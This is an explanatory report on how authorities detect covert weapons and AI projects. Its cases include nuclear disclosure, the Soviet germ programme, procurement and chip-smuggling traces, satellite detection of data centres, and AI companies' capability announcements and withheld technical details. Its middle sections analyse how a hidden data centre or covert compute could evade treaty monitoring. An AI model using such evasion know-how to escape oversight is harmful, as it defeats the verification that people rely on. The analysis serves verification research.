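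President F. W. de Klerk took office in 1989, as Cuban troops were leaving Angola and apartheid was nearing its end. He ordered the weapons dismantled, and South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991 without disclosing that it had ever had them. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that NPT members do not divert nuclear material to weapons, then examined the country's uranium stocks, but suspicion about its past persisted. On 24 March 1993, de Klerk told parliament that South Africa had built six devices and part of a seventh.

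When President F. W. de Klerk disclosed South Africa's nuclear weapons programme in 1993, he had more to gain from disclosure than from silence. He could present South Africa as the only country to have built nuclear weapons and given them up, and he faced no penalty because building them had broken no treaty. Inspectors visited the former weapons sites and found no sign that the declaration was incomplete, but officials had already destroyed most of the design records. The disclosure helped to verify disarmament, but it came too late to help stop the programme.

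### The Soviet germ programme

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. Members may not develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins as weapons, but the treaty had no inspectors. The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three official custodians, along with the United States and Britain.

Around the time the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, its leaders decided to expand its germ-weapons programme. In the early 1970s they created Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made medicines and vaccines. Some of its laboratories did lawful work, which provided cover for the rest. Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people, and its scientists worked on weapons based on plague, smallpox and anthrax, including strains meant to resist antibiotics. The defence ministry also ran its own germ-weapons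 plants.

An accident exposed one of the military plants. In early April 1979, it released anthrax spores over Sverdlovsk, an industrial city now called Yekaterinburg, and more than 60 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, which was plausible because people do catch anthrax from infected animals, and livestock in the area had died too. The United States publicly questioned this account in 1980. Soviet officials were still defending it in 1988, when they presented it to American scientists, some of whom found it convincing.

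The KGB had confiscated hospital records, but two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept tissue samples and notes. These showed that victims had inhaled the spores. After the Soviet Union collapsed, a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson interviewed survivors and relatives and mapped where each victim had been. On 2 April, most had been in a narrow strip running downwind from the plant, and animals had died further along the same line. Bad meat, the official explanation, would not have produced this pattern. Meselson had earlier thought that explanation credible, when outsiders could not visit to check it.

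Defectors revealed how large the programme was. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, fled to Britain in 1989. Margaret Thatcher and George H. W. Bush confronted Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev with the evidence but kept the matter private because they did not want to weaken him or endanger other arms agreements. Western experts visited several sites in January 1991, and their hosts denied everything. Biopreparat's deputy head, Kanatjan Alibekov, helped handle the visit. That December he toured former American germ-weapons facilities and found no secret counterpart to his programme. He emigrated to the United States in 1992 and, as Ken Alibek, later described Biopreparat in detail.

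Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in early 1992 and ordered an end to it. In May he told a newspaper that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Yeltsin had inherited the breach, although he had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, and he wanted better relations with the West. Russian officials later resumed denying that an offensive programme had existed.

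Publicity would have gained Soviet leaders nothing, because thousands of nuclear warheads already deterred an attack. An announcement would have discredited a government that presented itself as a champion of disarmament, and it could have led the United States, which had renounced germ weapons in 1969, to resume making them. Enemies would also have learned which vaccines, drugs and protective equipment to stockpile. In the toy model, these are the worst conditions for an authority hoping that violators will come forward: P was negative, K included a surprise weapon that no rival had, and q stayed low for years because there were no inspectors.

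### Conceal or reveal?

In *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017), political scientists Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long develop a theory of when states disclose what their forces can do. They begin with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union has built a machine that will destroy all life if anyone attacks it but has not yet told anyone, so the machine works but deters nobody. Real governments have a harder problem, because some capabilities stop working once an enemy knows about them. In the 1960s the United States could track Soviet missile submarines but kept this secret. The Soviets learned of it from spies and took countermeasures, and the United States needed years to recover part of its advantage.

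Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, find that states are more likely to reveal a capability that they could replace if disclosure ruined it and that the enemy would struggle to counter. Revealing it must also bring some political benefit, such as deterrence. They apply this theory to Cold War submarine tracking.

The United States has revealed some secret military capabilities and hidden others. In 1983 the Soviet air force shot down a Korean airliner, and the United States released intercepted radio messages to prove that Moscow was lying about it. Revealing the intercepts was less risky because the United States had other ways of listening and the Soviet air defence forces were slow to change their procedures. But it reportedly concealed a programme called CANOPY WING, which could disrupt Soviet military communications, because the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses cheaply.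 Software-based weapons, including some military uses of AI, can be just as easy to counter once revealed.

A government can also reveal what a weapon does while hiding how it works. The United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft worked while feeding them false technical details. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, a largely favourable review of Green and Long's article, focuses on this option and argues that states need not conceal or reveal a capability entirely. Holmes adds that a weapon may fail when needed if its users can never practise with it openly. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020), in *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks*, debate another risk of disclosure, that the technology will spread to others.

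The germ programme fits the theory well. Defenders can prepare for a particular germ if they know about it in time, so disclosure would have reduced the programme's military value. But the programme also breached a treaty the Soviet Union had helped create, and the Soviet Union would probably have hidden that breach even if no countermeasures had existed. This case therefore cannot show how much the military reasoning mattered.

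The nuclear cases are harder to explain. A finished bomb works just as well when the enemy knows about it, and no cheap defence exists, so the theory predicts that states will disclose it. India, Pakistan and North Korea did. Israel and South Africa stayed silent because openness would have brought diplomatic and economic penalties. Green and Long's two considerations leave out those penalties, and they were designed for capabilities that, unlike a finished bomb, depend on secrecy. Israel and Pakistan after May 1998 differed mostly in their audiences. Israel's enemies already believed it had the bomb and the United States preferred not to discuss it, whereas Sharif had to satisfy a public that wanted a nuclear test.

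The theory does help explain when states announce their weapons. An unfinished bomb is easy to counter, since a rival can bomb the factory or cut off supplies, and an ally can threaten sanctions before the test. Israeli aircraft destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. Hours before its tests in 1998, Pakistan said it had intelligence of an imminent Indian attack on its nuclear sites, which India denied. States that intended to announce their weapons therefore had good reason to keep quiet until an announcement could no longer prevent them from getting the bomb.

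## Traces of secret research in public records

An unannounced project still has to recruit staff, buy equipment and use power, and its scientists may keep publishing. These activities can leave evidence in public records, just as He Jiankui's project left an entry in a clinical trial registry. How useful such evidence is to an authority depends on whether the violator could easily avoid leaving it, whether it shows the forbidden act or only related activity, and whether anyone is looking for it.

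### Missing papers

In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own. Two years later Flyorov, by then a Red Army lieutenant, searched foreign journals for new papers on fission and found none. According to the Linda Hall Library, he wrote to Stalin that the Germans, British and Americans must be working on a bomb and the Soviet Union needed its own programme.

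Flyorov was right about the Americans, whose physicists had agreed in 1940 to hold back papers that might help Germany. The absence of papers was informative because fission had recently been one of the busiest subjects in physics. Flyorov could not tell from it how far the work had got, and he might have been wrong about the cause, since the war had also moved many physicists to radar.

The Kremlin had been warned before his letter arrived. Soviet spies learned of the British and American work soon after Germany invaded in June 1941, according to Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies*. Stalin started a small programme in late 1942 or early 1943. The Wilson Center's note on a letter by Kurchatov, the physicist who led the programme, attributes the decision to both intelligence reports and prodding from scientists.

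The Americans could have disguised the gap by continuing to publish harmless papers on fission, though this would have taken some of their physicists' time. A similar gap would be weaker evidence of secret research in AI, where companies often withhold their methods for commercial reasons.

### A preprint and its list of grants

On 14 October 2022, a team at Boston University posted a preprint, a paper not yet peer reviewed, about the virus that causes COVID-19. The team wanted to know why the Omicron variant causes milder disease, so they put Omicron's spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells, on a strain from early in the pandemic. This *chimeric*, or hybrid, virus killed 80% of the mice infected with it (Gillum and Vogel, 2022). The original strain killed all the mice infected with it, according to Live Science's *Lab-made COVID-19 hybrid sparks controversy*, but some headlines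 announced a deadly new virus.

The preprint credited five grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Offord reports in *US Agency to Look into Project on Modified Coronavirus* that NIH's infectious disease institute had not known the work involved a hybrid virus. The laboratory's director replied that the team had no duty to tell the institute, because its money had not paid for that part of the research.

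The NIH wrote to the university on 20 October. Five days later, Waters (2022), the university's associate provost for research, replied that the researchers should not have cited three of the five grants, because the experiment neither arose from them nor fell within their scope. The other two had paid for laboratory instruments. The Brink's *BU Responds to NIH Funding Clarification Request after False Stories* reports that the university said it had funded the study itself and that the researchers would correct the citations. There is no publicly known finding that the team broke a rule.

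A preprint is much better evidence than a missing paper because it describes the method and the result. But the NIH learned of the hybrid only after it existed, and it based its claim to have a say on the list of grants. The researchers could have left out most of that list without losing anything, and according to the university they should have. A privately funded laboratory would have had no federal grants to cite. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) found that the dispute exposed loopholes in American rules that let risky experiments go unnoticed.

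### Purchases

A government can silence its own scientists more easily than its foreign suppliers. To enrich uranium for a bomb, Pakistan needed thousands of centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that separate lighter uranium atoms from heavier ones. It bought many of the parts in Europe in the 1970s. In 1978 the British MP Frank Allaun asked in Parliament about a sale to Pakistan of inverters, which control the speed of electric motors. The buyers had said the inverters were for a textile mill, but Britain used similar ones in its own enrichment plant. Britain restricted exports of inverters later that year, after a first batch had reached Pakistan.

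An inverter has many lawful uses, so the purchase alone did not prove that Pakistan was enriching uranium. Suspicion grew as investigators matched the purchase with orders for special steel and vacuum valves. Even if Pakistan used middlemen and false descriptions, it still had to obtain the parts.

China's armed forces reveal some of their plans in public calls for bids. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined thousands of these requests from 2023 and 2024 and found that the military was seeking AI for uses including command, surveillance and targeting. A request shows what a buyer wants, but not whether a supplier delivered it or whether it works. Contract awards are stronger evidence, and an earlier CSET study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil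 Fusion*, used them to identify 338 suppliers of AI-related goods and services, almost three-quarters of which reported no state ownership.

Some buyers name products they are not supposed to have. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Costello (2026), of the data company WireScreen, analysed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records and found many notices that openly named restricted Nvidia chips. *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*, from Tom's Hardware, describes a Bloomberg finding that developers of 39 planned data centres in western China also named restricted Nvidia chips in their permit documents. These buyers had little reason to be discreet, because American export law mainly punishes sellers, and a vague notice might attract the wrong bids. A company that faced prison for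 buying the chips would probably not name them.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much chip smuggling comes to light. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, counts chips in *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same computing power. Indictments and investigative reporting pointed to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents diverted to China or missing by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's median estimate of the true total is 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The public evidence therefore covers about 45% of the median estimate, but less than a fifth of the total at the top of the range.

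### Hiring

In February 2015 the battery maker A123 Systems sued Apple for hiring away its engineers, and alleged that Apple was building a large battery division. Apple could hardly have concealed the departures from A123. Journalists connected the lawsuit with Apple's recruitment of car engineers and reported that the company was developing an electric car. The hires showed that Apple was interested in cars, but outsiders could not tell how far the work had progressed. Apple abandoned the project in 2024 without ever selling a car.

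*AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests combining job advertisements with data on electricity, water use and construction to spot hidden AI projects. Its author calls the idea "still very raw". *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing international AI agreements, only two of which include monitoring where researchers work.

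Job advertisements are the weakest part of this evidence. A developer with a large lawful business can move its own staff to a forbidden project, and any advertisement it did place would look like many others. The disappearance of well-known researchers is harder to hide, because their colleagues will wonder where they went. Nobody seems to have exposed a covert AI project this way yet.

### Buildings, power and permits

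The largest AI models need data centres that are hard to overlook. Epoch AI finds them through news reports, company announcements and satellite images, then looks for rows of cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation. Local permits help too. In the United States, diesel generators normally need an air-quality permit, and the application may give their number and power.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how analysts estimate a site's computing power from a photograph. They count the cooling units and the fans on each, estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, and infer how much power the computers use. They then divide that by the power each chip needs, including its share of the power used by the server and network, to get the number of chips. When analysts do not know which chips a site holds, they guess from what the owner was buying at the time.

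One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers with two fans each. From the size of the fans, Epoch AI estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit document gives the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute. By an industry rule of thumb, three gallons per minute remove 4,396 watts of heat, so the permit implies

144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 211.7 MW.

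Few estimates are that close. Epoch AI warns that the true cooling capacity can be anywhere from half to twice its model's figure, though it has not seen errors that large in practice. It expects 80% of its estimates of computer power to be within a factor of 1.4. It once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

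On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. A year earlier the figure was 15%, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Most of the missing sites are probably not secret, because the database concentrates on large sites in the United States and some Amazon buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside.

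Even a perfect map of data centres would not show what their computers are doing, and a forbidden training run would look much like a lawful one from the outside. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, for example, estimates that the site holds the equivalent of 199,000 H100s, but describes its use by Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, as "speculative".

### How large a hidden data centre could be

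The operators in Epoch AI's database are not trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten ask how small a data centre must be before outsiders can't tell it from an ordinary building.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Data centres worldwide at or above this power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large chillers or cooling towers, unusual on a building this small | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Between roughly 1,325 and 30,000 |
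| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a shipping container | 10,000 to 30,000 |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most unconcealed data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. That figure relies on a single test of software that recognises data centres in satellite images. The software found every site above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. They cannot rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, and they do not estimate the probability of finding one. They note that intelligence agencies may have better methods than the public ones they studied.

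An owner could hide the computers in an ordinary industrial building, underground or under water. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers a disguised industrial building the easiest option. An underwater site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be feasible and hard to spot once built, but its hardware would need so many maintenance visits that they might reveal the site.

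The power supply is also difficult to hide. Scher and Thiergart (2025) calculate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, which a state might supply covertly with a reactor like those on some aircraft carriers. Scher and colleagues (2025) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that burying a power line instead would take a long time, and that satellites could see the construction.

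Using several methods is more likely to expose a site than using any one of them, but only if they can fail separately. Suppose, with arbitrary numbers, that satellites, power records and informants each have a 30% chance of exposing a site. If the chances are independent, the site has a 0.7³, or 34%, chance of staying hidden. If the owner builds the site in a mine with its own generator, satellites and power records may both fail, leaving only the 30% chance that informants expose it.

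An authority could look for the chips instead of the building. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, and their sales records can show who bought the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data linking 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. They expect investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million, or 5%, unaccounted for.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more optimistic because it assumes a treaty in which the United States and China both control chip production and can search the records. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay about the group's proposal, reports its estimate that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes a more precise version, which assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before the treaty and that both governments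 are competent. China could then obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (80% confidence interval) without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence of violation". The group says that its members had different intuitions about covert projects.

A small share can still be a lot of computing power. The group's median estimate for a secret project is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before accounting for the chance of discovery. That is more than seven times Epoch AI's estimate for the Omaha site.

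How well such searches work depends on who conducts them. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) finds that the strongest nuclear inspection and monitoring systems have had no known major failures, whereas weaker predecessors missed some serious violations, though this record cannot include violations that nobody has discovered. Nuclear monitors also have legal powers and, to detect tests, a network of about 300 sensor stations, while much of the public search for AI data centres depends on researchers with commercial satellite images.

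### What a published clue teaches

Reporting a trace also shows future violators what to hide. In 2023 The Wall Street Journal reported that studies by American think tanks, based on open Chinese sources, had prompted Beijing to restrict foreign access to some databases. CSET still found thousands of military procurement requests from 2023 and 2024. Closing off public bidding altogether would make it harder for the armed forces to find suppliers.

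Buyers of restricted chips can adapt more easily. WireScreen describes Chinese military buyers turning to shell companies, renamed firms, rented computing power and Chinese-branded servers with American chips inside. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found 56 restricted Nvidia chips in purchases by Chinese universities and research institutes between July 2025 and January 2026. The buyers had bundled the chips into contracts worth millions of dollars, but bundling is a normal way to buy equipment and does not prove an attempt to hide them. C4ADS could count only chips named in the records, and buyers can leave the names out in future.

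An authority can protect a clue by keeping it secret, but it may then struggle to persuade others that a breach took place. Publicity does the least damage to clues that are hard to remove. Epoch AI's method of identifying data centres by their cooling equipment is public, for example, but the owner of 100,000 chips must still get rid of more than 100 MW of heat.

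## What AI developers announce and what they withhold

Outsiders learn what an AI company does inside its data centres mostly from what it chooses to publish. A *capability announcement* is a public statement of what a model can do, such as a test score, a proof or a demonstration. *Technical disclosure* is published information about how the company built the model, including the data, methods and computing power it used. AI companies used to publish both together. The leading ones now announce increasingly impressive capabilities but withhold most of the technical information.

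### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a *language model* (a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next). The company published samples of the model's writing, including a fluent news story about English-speaking unicorns. But it initially released only a much smaller version, saying people might use the full one to mass-produce misleading text. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

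By then, two young computer scientists had already built and released their own copy. OpenAI had withheld the model but published most of the details of how it was made. Its paper described the design, explained how the company had collected text from eight million web pages, and reported that the model had 1.5 billion *parameters*, the values a model adjusts during training. In 2020, OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 still gave the number of parameters (175 billion), the sources of the data and the amount of computation used in training (about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP). One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and the total is a standard measure of the size of a training run.

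OpenAI's report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, included results from dozens of exams and other tests, among them a simulated bar exam on which GPT-4 scored in about the top 10% of test-takers. But OpenAI left out the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". One chart compared GPT-4 with smaller models but showed their training compute only as fractions of GPT-4's, so readers could not work out the real figure. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason at that point and that the company's earlier openness had been a mistake.

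OpenAI explained how it had made GPT-2 but did not let outsiders use the model. When it later sold access to GPT-4, it did not disclose how it had made that model.

### What a company gains by announcing

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) notes that companies publish test results to present their models as more capable than competitors', and that investors, the media and the public use these results to judge which models are most useful.

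Some announcements come at convenient times for fundraising. In May 2026, OpenAI said an internal model had solved a problem the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The news came days before OpenAI was expected to file to sell shares to the public, according to BeInCrypto's *OpenAI Model Autonomously Cracks 80-Year Math Problem, Shifting AI Research Stakes*. The timing could be a coincidence.

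There is less direct evidence about recruitment. Apple, known for its secrecy, announced in 2016 that it would let its AI researchers publish, which commentators widely saw as an attempt to attract scientists who wanted academic recognition. Researchers at AI companies also seem to enjoy showing people what they have made. In July 2025, an unreleased OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In a post that the programmer Simon Willison quoted, OpenAI's Noam Brown wrote that people at such companies usually know what the best models can do "months before anyone else", but that "today, everyone gets to see where the frontier is".

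Announcements can also influence policy. When OpenAI announced GPT-2, it urged governments to monitor the effects of AI more systematically. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers have an incentive to disclose information that would convince policymakers they are managing serious risks. But this incentive favours evidence of good safeguards, and a company that had broken a rule would have little of it.

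### Models announced before their release

A company can gain much of this benefit before anyone outside can use the model. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* reports that when OpenAI announced its Olympiad result, it had no plans to release that model or a similar one for months, and Brown did not share the technical details. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions*, published in February 2026, presents another internal model's attempts at ten research-level problems. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* reports that the company first claimed six correct solutions and then withdrew one of those claims.

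**Mythos.** On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available, because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the model had already found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities. Anthropic gave access to partners such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations, so they could secure their software first.

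Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview but published a great deal about its abilities. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* describes a 244-page model card, the first Anthropic had issued for a model it was not selling to the general public. WaveSpeed's *What is Claude Mythos Preview* quotes some of the scores. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, compared with 80.8% for Anthropic's previous best model. On the 2026 US Mathematical Olympiad it scored 97.6%, compared with 42.3% for the earlier model.

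Anthropic may not have chosen the timing freely, since hints of the model had appeared in leaked materials two weeks earlier, according to VibeCodeHQ's *Anthropic Just Launched Project Glasswing With Claude Mythos* (2026). The model was also in use before the public heard of it. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's statements that staff used Mythos widely late in its development and that it made them four times as productive on average. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology.

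**Navier–Stokes.** On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems, mathematical questions that each carry a $1 million reward. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and OpenAI proved that, under a smooth outside force, the speed in these equations can become infinite within a finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* attributes the result to 10,000 AI agents running on a model that the public could not use. OpenAI called the model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", then its best public model, and said it was still training it.

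Competition for credit sped up the work and the announcement. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI began work on 1 September, after its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems. Its agents finished on 5 September, and OpenAI announced the result three days later. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the problem with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, said OpenAI had adopted their approach after hearing of their unpublished work. OpenAI denied having seen it.

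**The 722 manuscripts.** OpenAI then told mathematicians that the model had produced many more results, but gave no details. It approached several of them about forming an advisory board, and they set up an independent one, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). The group received more than 600 replies to a survey before issuing its advice on 29 September. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) begins by asking AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use.

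A week later, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, all produced by the same unreleased model that had solved Navier–Stokes. OpenAI rejected AGMAI's request to stop. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that testing internal models on mathematics would help it develop better tools for science. The Association for Human Mathematics, a group of critics, called the release "a demonstration of power" rather than of scholarship (AHM, 2026).

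OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction the other two relied on. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), another 14 papers had needed repairs by 10 October, which is normal in advanced mathematics.

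The release also included the number of problems attempted, which companies often leave out. When OpenAI announced ten earlier results in August, Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had not said how many other problems the model had failed to solve. In October, OpenAI said it had tried about 4,000 problems. It reported progress on 372 of them, or about 9%. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 6% of all the problems attempted.

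### What a computer-checked proof shows

Announcements about AI mathematics have not always been reliable. In October 2025, OpenAI staff promoted solutions that GPT-5 had supposedly found to open Erdős problems. The model had found the solutions in existing papers, and the executive Kevin Weil deleted a post about it. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* describes the backlash.

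OpenAI can now support many of its claims with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every logical step. Readers only have to confirm that the formal statement matches the company's claim and then run the check.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains how the first part can go wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. If someone writes this in Lean for all "natural numbers", the statement is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will accept the statement as meaningful but reject any proof of it. A careless translation could also produce a statement that is true but much weaker than the one in the paper.

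Around 45% of the 722 manuscripts came with some Lean code, but the three that OpenAI withdrew did not. Of 290 theorems with code, Xena counts about 38 whose code does not even state the paper's main result. For example, one manuscript claims to prove a 1960 conjecture in algebra, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw that a paper came with Lean code might have assumed that a computer had checked its main result.

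OpenAI's most recent release raises the same question. On 4 December 2026 it published a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any space with the overall shape of a four-dimensional sphere has the same smooth structure. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), a public build of the code reports that Lean accepted the proof of one counterexample. One is enough to refute the conjecture, but the six accompanying papers claim infinitely many.

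Running the check can also take a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to examine a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the proof's 13 million lines exhausted the memory of the author's machine. Anthropic had to lend a computer with 96 processor cores, whereas an authority would want its own hardware.

In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that an AI model translating a written proof into Lean may fill a gap with a different argument, so a successful check does not show that the written version is correct. They conclude that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not match its written one. This matters to mathematicians who want to learn from the written proof, but the Lean proof is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true.

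Outsiders can't learn much about the model from any of this. A correct proof would look the same whether an AI found it alone or a mathematician supplied the main idea. It would be hard to produce 722 manuscripts without a very capable model, but single results leave more room for doubt. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that OpenAI said nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. OpenAI published the prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results.

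The numbers that OpenAI released describe the cost of finding the proofs. For the October papers, this was an average of three hours of "ChatGPT Pro thinking compute" per result. For Navier–Stokes, the agents produced about 130 billion output *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, according to a statement that Willison quotes. As a rule of thumb, a model with N active parameters uses about 2N FLOP to produce each token, so the total is roughly

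2N × 1.3 × 10¹¹ FLOP.

That comes to 2.6 × 10²² FLOP if N is 100 billion and 2.6 × 10²³ if N is a trillion. The second figure is almost as much as OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Outsiders cannot tell which is closer without knowing the model's size, and neither figure includes the computing power used to train the model.

### What the Transparency Index measures

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on how much they disclose about their main models. Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT published its third edition in December 2025. They rated 13 companies on 100 indicators, with one point for each piece of information the company had made public. Two researchers scored each indicator independently and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then respond, and their responses raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

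The average score was about 40, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the first edition's 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Mistral's score fell by 37 points, Meta's by 29 and OpenAI's by 14. Google lost six points, Anthropic five and Amazon two.

These falls reflect changes in the test as well as any change in behaviour. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new, 36 were altered and only nine stayed the same. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) says that the team deliberately made several indicators harder to satisfy. It also scored four companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney. Only seven companies submitted reports on themselves, compared with 14 in 2024, so the researchers had to search for information on the others. Companies that prepare their own reports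 tend to score higher. Mistral submitted a report in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta and OpenAI submitted reports in both years, so a missing report cannot explain their falls.

Some companies did become more secretive by any measure. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer and one of the highest-scoring companies, disclosed in 2024 that it had used 6 × 10²³ FLOP to train its main model, but gave no such figure for the model assessed in 2025. A 2026 edition could show whether the decline has continued, but none seems to have appeared by early December.

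The Index is more useful here for what it reveals about the gap between capabilities and methods.

| Information | Companies that disclosed it, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Who provided the computing power | 9 |
| Amount of training data | 5 |
| Results of risk tests, published at release | 4 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the capability tests | 2 |
| Computing power used in the final training run | 2 |
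| Total cost of building the model | 2 |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |

The last row affects how far to trust the first. A model that has seen the test questions in training may score well by remembering the answers, and no company published enough to rule this out. Test scores are therefore much weaker evidence of capability than Lean proofs of previously unsolved problems.

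Only IBM and Writer, which mainly sell to businesses, disclosed their training compute. Wan and colleagues observe that developers say least about computing power for the models thought to have used the most. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most three of the 34 points for information about how they built their models. A limit on very large training runs would apply to companies like these.

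### Reasons for withholding, and replies to them

Companies that withhold technical information mostly cite competition as the reason. They spend heavily on chips and data centres, and Wan and colleagues suggest that the companies see this investment as an advantage to protect. Charnock and colleagues add that details about internal models could alert rivals to a new training run long before release.

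IBM earned every available point for information about how it built its model, which shows that a company can disclose this information and stay in business. But IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, and OpenAI spent "millions of dollars" on the Navier–Stokes effort alone. A company competing to build the most capable model has more to lose by revealing its methods. This is a stronger reason to withhold a description of a new training technique than to withhold a single figure for total compute in FLOP, which OpenAI published for GPT-3.

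Lawsuits also deter disclosure. Authors and publishers have sued several developers for training on copyrighted work, and Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. A company that lists its data sources could help the next plaintiff. Publishing the results of risk tests might also make a company easier to sue if the model later causes the harm it tested for. These risks give the company good reason to stay silent, but they don't justify an authority in accepting that silence, since the information is damaging because it may point to a breach. The risk of being sued also gives companies no reason to hide how much compute they used for training.

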